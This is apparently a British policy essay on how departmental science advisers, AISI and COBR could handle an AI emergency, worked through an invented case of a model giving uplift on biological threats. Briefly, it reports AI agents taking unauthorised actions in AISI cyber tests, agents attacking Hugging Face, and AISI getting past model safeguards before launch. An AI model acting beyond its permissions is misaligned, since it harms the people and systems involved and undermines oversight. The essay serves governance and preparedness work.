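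Few advisers could judge a test of an advanced model, though some have had the background. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists Chris Johnson, then the science department's adviser, as Britain's member of the panel for the international assessment that followed the Bletchley summit. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineer, was chief scientific adviser for national security from 2015 to 2021. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), he called the government's capacity to gather and analyse scientific and technical intelligence "inadequate", referring mainly to material that is not secret. If the government struggles to interpret published research, appointing one or two more computer scientists as advisers will not be enough.

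Ministers also need someone who can question AISI. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its routine cyber tests. The consultancy Public Digital praised the depth and clarity of AISI's account in *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026). The praise seems fair, but the incident shows that expert testers can be surprised by their own tests.

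An adviser who challenges AISI's test results but knows less than the testers may only cause delay, or give a reluctant minister an excuse to wait. This risk is smaller if advisers question the parts they understand. AISI should therefore judge what a model can do, and the adviser should judge whether the experiment supports the claim and what that means for the department.

### An invented case: help with a biological threat

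The case below is invented, but the risk is not far-fetched. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. It also reported that AISI had found models improving at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes, from start to finish.

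There is also a partial precedent. In a Lords exchange in June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of these weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that the company released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch but did not address the rest of the claim.

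Suppose an American company plans to release a new model on a Wednesday, and AISI finishes testing it on the Monday of the week before. For the tests, AISI asked 40 volunteers with biology degrees to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Of the 20 who used the model as well as the internet, 12 wrote a workable plan, compared with 4 of the 20 who had only the internet. AISI concludes that the model gives significant help with a biological threat.

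AISI tells the company and the Prime Minister's office the same day. It may not be free to tell anyone else, because it tests models by invitation and the company may have limited who can see the results. If lawyers have to settle whether the health department counts as "the government", AISI must wait for them before sharing the finding. It could avoid this delay if every testing agreement let it share serious findings with named officials in other departments. This is an inference from the example, and nobody appears to have proposed it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed a stronger measure, an emergency power to obtain information from AI companies, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

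The Prime Minister's officials then have to decide how worried to be. With groups this small, twelve successes against four could plausibly reflect a true improvement of anywhere from 12 to 68 percentage points. Since nobody has agreed in advance what counts as "significant", a cautious official may ask AISI to repeat the test with more volunteers. The request is scientifically reasonable, but it could use up most of the time before the release.

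The Home Office is responsible for counter-terrorism, and its adviser studies how people respond to terrorist threats. She could tell ministers whether a public warning would mainly help people or mainly advertise the model. She may want to consult academics who know the pathogen, but security clearance could prevent this. Wallich told GovInsider that lengthy vetting can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. The Home Office could clear a few specialists beforehand, and AISI could write an account without the dangerous details for people who have no clearance.

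The health department's adviser could test the finding. An adviser who runs clinical trials would ask whether AISI had assigned the volunteers to the two groups at random, and whether the judges knew which plans came from which group. She would also ask how many of the 12 could have carried out their plan in a laboratory, which is much harder than writing it. She could also find out whether hospital laboratories would recognise the first cases and how much of the right medicine the country holds. For this she needs to know the type of threat but not the company's name, which AISI can withhold.

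The scientists best placed to say whether the plans would work are at the Ministry of Defence's Porton Down laboratories. The ministry's current adviser is a biochemist. But if the post were vacant, as it was in January 2025, and a temporary adviser covered it two days a week, a message AISI sent on a Monday could wait until Thursday. Naming a deputy with the authority to act would remove the delay, as would a rule that such messages go directly to Porton Down.

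The table compares the two routes, using invented dates and counting the Monday of AISI's finding as day 1.

| Step | If each obstacle causes a delay | If officials have prepared |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tells the Prime Minister's office | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Officials accept that the finding is serious | Day 5 | Day 1 |
| Home Office and health advisers see it | Day 8 | Day 2 |
| Defence scientists judge the plans | Day 15 | Day 4 |
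| COBR meets | Day 16 | Day 5 |
| The company's planned release | Day 10 | Day 10 |

The Prime Minister could skip most of these steps and call COBR on the first evening. Ministers would then discuss a success rate that no one outside AISI had examined, with advisers who had heard about it an hour earlier.

COBR could also do little about the model. Ministers could ask the company to wait, but it could refuse. The American government has more power. In the June exchange, a peer said the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off Mythos and Fable for everyone except US citizens, and the minister confirmed that the models were unavailable worldwide.

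The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed giving British ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties support the proposal. But the power would apply only to data centres in Britain, so it would not stop a model on American servers from answering questions from British users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal includes a power to restrict access to models, which would suit this case better.

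Advisers would help COBR most by identifying measures that need nobody's permission. Officials could alert hospital laboratories, check medicine stocks and ask firms that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their customers more closely. These steps would help even if the model is released on schedule. AISI's testers are unlikely to know how long each would take.

### Triggers for briefing ministers

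Several people have proposed deciding in advance which findings require action. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (October 2026), Raj Panjabi argued that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that governments needed clear triggers before a crisis. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require American developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, and to report certain later events to the government as incidents. In Britain, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan in September 2026 what reporting requirements existed for incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and whether he thought they were adequate.

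None of these proposals specifies when departmental advisers should be alerted. A simple rule, again an inference, would be for AISI to tell the Home Office, health and defence advisers on the same day that a model at least doubles the success rate in a test like the one above. Doubling is a crude standard, but it is good enough for triggering a briefing, since a false alarm would take up only an hour of a few busy people's time. A threshold for banning a model would need much better evidence, as the limit for flying through volcanic ash did.

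Officials may relax when a result falls just below a fixed threshold, so AISI should remain free to raise any other concerns. The EU's scientific panel can similarly send an alert about any concrete risk at EU level.

The trigger also has to start a planned response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for full emergency response protocols for cases in which people lose control of an AI system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants the government to test its readiness regularly, with leading AI companies taking part. An exercise based on the invented case might take a day and would immediately show if the defence post was empty.

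### Deputies and shared posts

Each department's adviser could have a deputy who understands AI. Nobody appears to have proposed this, and the idea is inferred from two existing practices. The advisers' deputies meet every month, and training that Wallich and a colleague developed at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants. The course gives a basic understanding of what the newest models can do, which would help a deputy ask AISI sensible questions but not check its results.

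Specialist deputies would be more useful but much harder to find. If each of the 15 ministerial departments in the CSA Network hired one at AISI's top pay of £145,000, the salaries would come to about £2.2 million a year. The government could afford that, but the deputies would come from the small group of people AISI is also trying to hire. It would be better to start with the Home Office, health and defence, and to train existing deputies elsewhere.

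Recruitment rules would also have to become more flexible. Wallich said that rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists, and that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare skills. Ministries could copy the "Class Approvals" that AISI has piloted, which allow faster hiring while keeping interviews and oversight.

Sharing staff between AISI and departments would take fewer recruits. Someone might spend three days a week testing models at AISI and two in the health department, with security clearance and access to company data already arranged. No published proposal recommends such posts for departmental advisers, but Leung now works for both AISI and the AI Taskforce, which shows that the arrangement is possible.

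The drawback of joint posts is that someone who works for AISI is badly placed to challenge it. They are therefore safer for deputies than for chief scientific advisers, who should be able to disagree with AISI without damaging their own careers there. Funding could also be an obstacle. Finkelstein told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the "accounting officer model" made it hard for departments to act together. Under this model, the most senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending, which gives that official little reason to pay for another department's staff. Joint posts would fit Finkelstein's preference for mechanisms that let departments work together in more detail, rather than more control by the Cabinet Office.

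### An expert group for AI emergencies

The most developed proposal for using outside experts is LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which recommended ways for the US government to bring in AI security specialists for short-term service during a crisis. The report found that keeping hundreds of them on permanent staff at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that existing pay ceilings would probably make it impossible. Federal hiring also takes months, and a crisis may allow only days. LawAI listed seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of a model to design biological agents.

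Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommended expert-to-expert networks between countries, and cited the existing networks of cyber security specialists. According to Chatham House, the response to WannaCry, the 2017 computer worm that disrupted NHS hospitals, showed how useful such networks were.

Britain already has parts of such a group. GO-Science keeps the register of experts that the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted, and the Council for Science and Technology has an AI subgroup, as a peer mentioned in the June exchange. The obvious next step is a standing AI panel that SAGE could call on, like the modelling group that served it during Covid-19. It should include people from the affected departments, because the Covid-19 modellers worked too long without the behavioural scientists.

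The hardest question is whether to admit people who work for AI companies. They often have the most current knowledge, but they would be judging their employers or their competitors. The EU's panel excludes them. The British group could question them as witnesses but exclude them when it agrees its advice. They would still need clearance in advance, because vetting that began on the day of an emergency would not finish until the emergency was over.

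### Publishing advice and giving AISI legal independence

No rule entitled De Zoete and Burnikell to publish their November letter, and a prime minister who disliked the warning could have kept it private. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended publishing emergency advice early in general, but AI needs a more careful version of that recommendation. In the invented case, an announcement on day 1 would tell anyone who wanted to cause harm which model to use.

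A sensible compromise would be to publish AISI's conclusion and its level of confidence after a fixed period, while withholding its test methods. Departments could also say whether their advisers agreed. This is also an inference, not a published proposal. The government often cites national security as a reason for silence, and MPs have become impatient with that argument. In July 2026 the Commons science committee rejected the claim that publishing a strategy on Britain's sovereign technology would endanger the country, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. But such a strategy is much less sensitive than a way round a model's safeguards, so the committee's reasoning supports publishing AISI's conclusions more than its test methods.

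The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed making AISI an independent technical body. According to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), the AI Taskforce was to take over responsibility for AISI in the July reorganisation. If so, the people who test AI answer to a taskforce whose job is to spread its use, which strengthens the case for independence.

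Independence could weaken AISI's influence, which comes partly from being close to the Prime Minister. A body with its own board and building might wait longer for replies to its letters. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving AISI's director a legal right to write to the Prime Minister and to publish the letter after a set time.

Independence alone would not give AISI any power over companies. In the June exchange, a peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks. That works for an AI tool that reads brain scans, because it clearly belongs to medicine, but the model in the invented case belongs to no sector until somebody misuses it.

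A power to delay would matter most for companies that want to sell in Britain. It would be harder to use if the US government cut off AISI's access again. Until Parliament legislates, AISI has to persuade companies to wait, and it would have a better chance if the health and defence advisers had already confirmed the danger.
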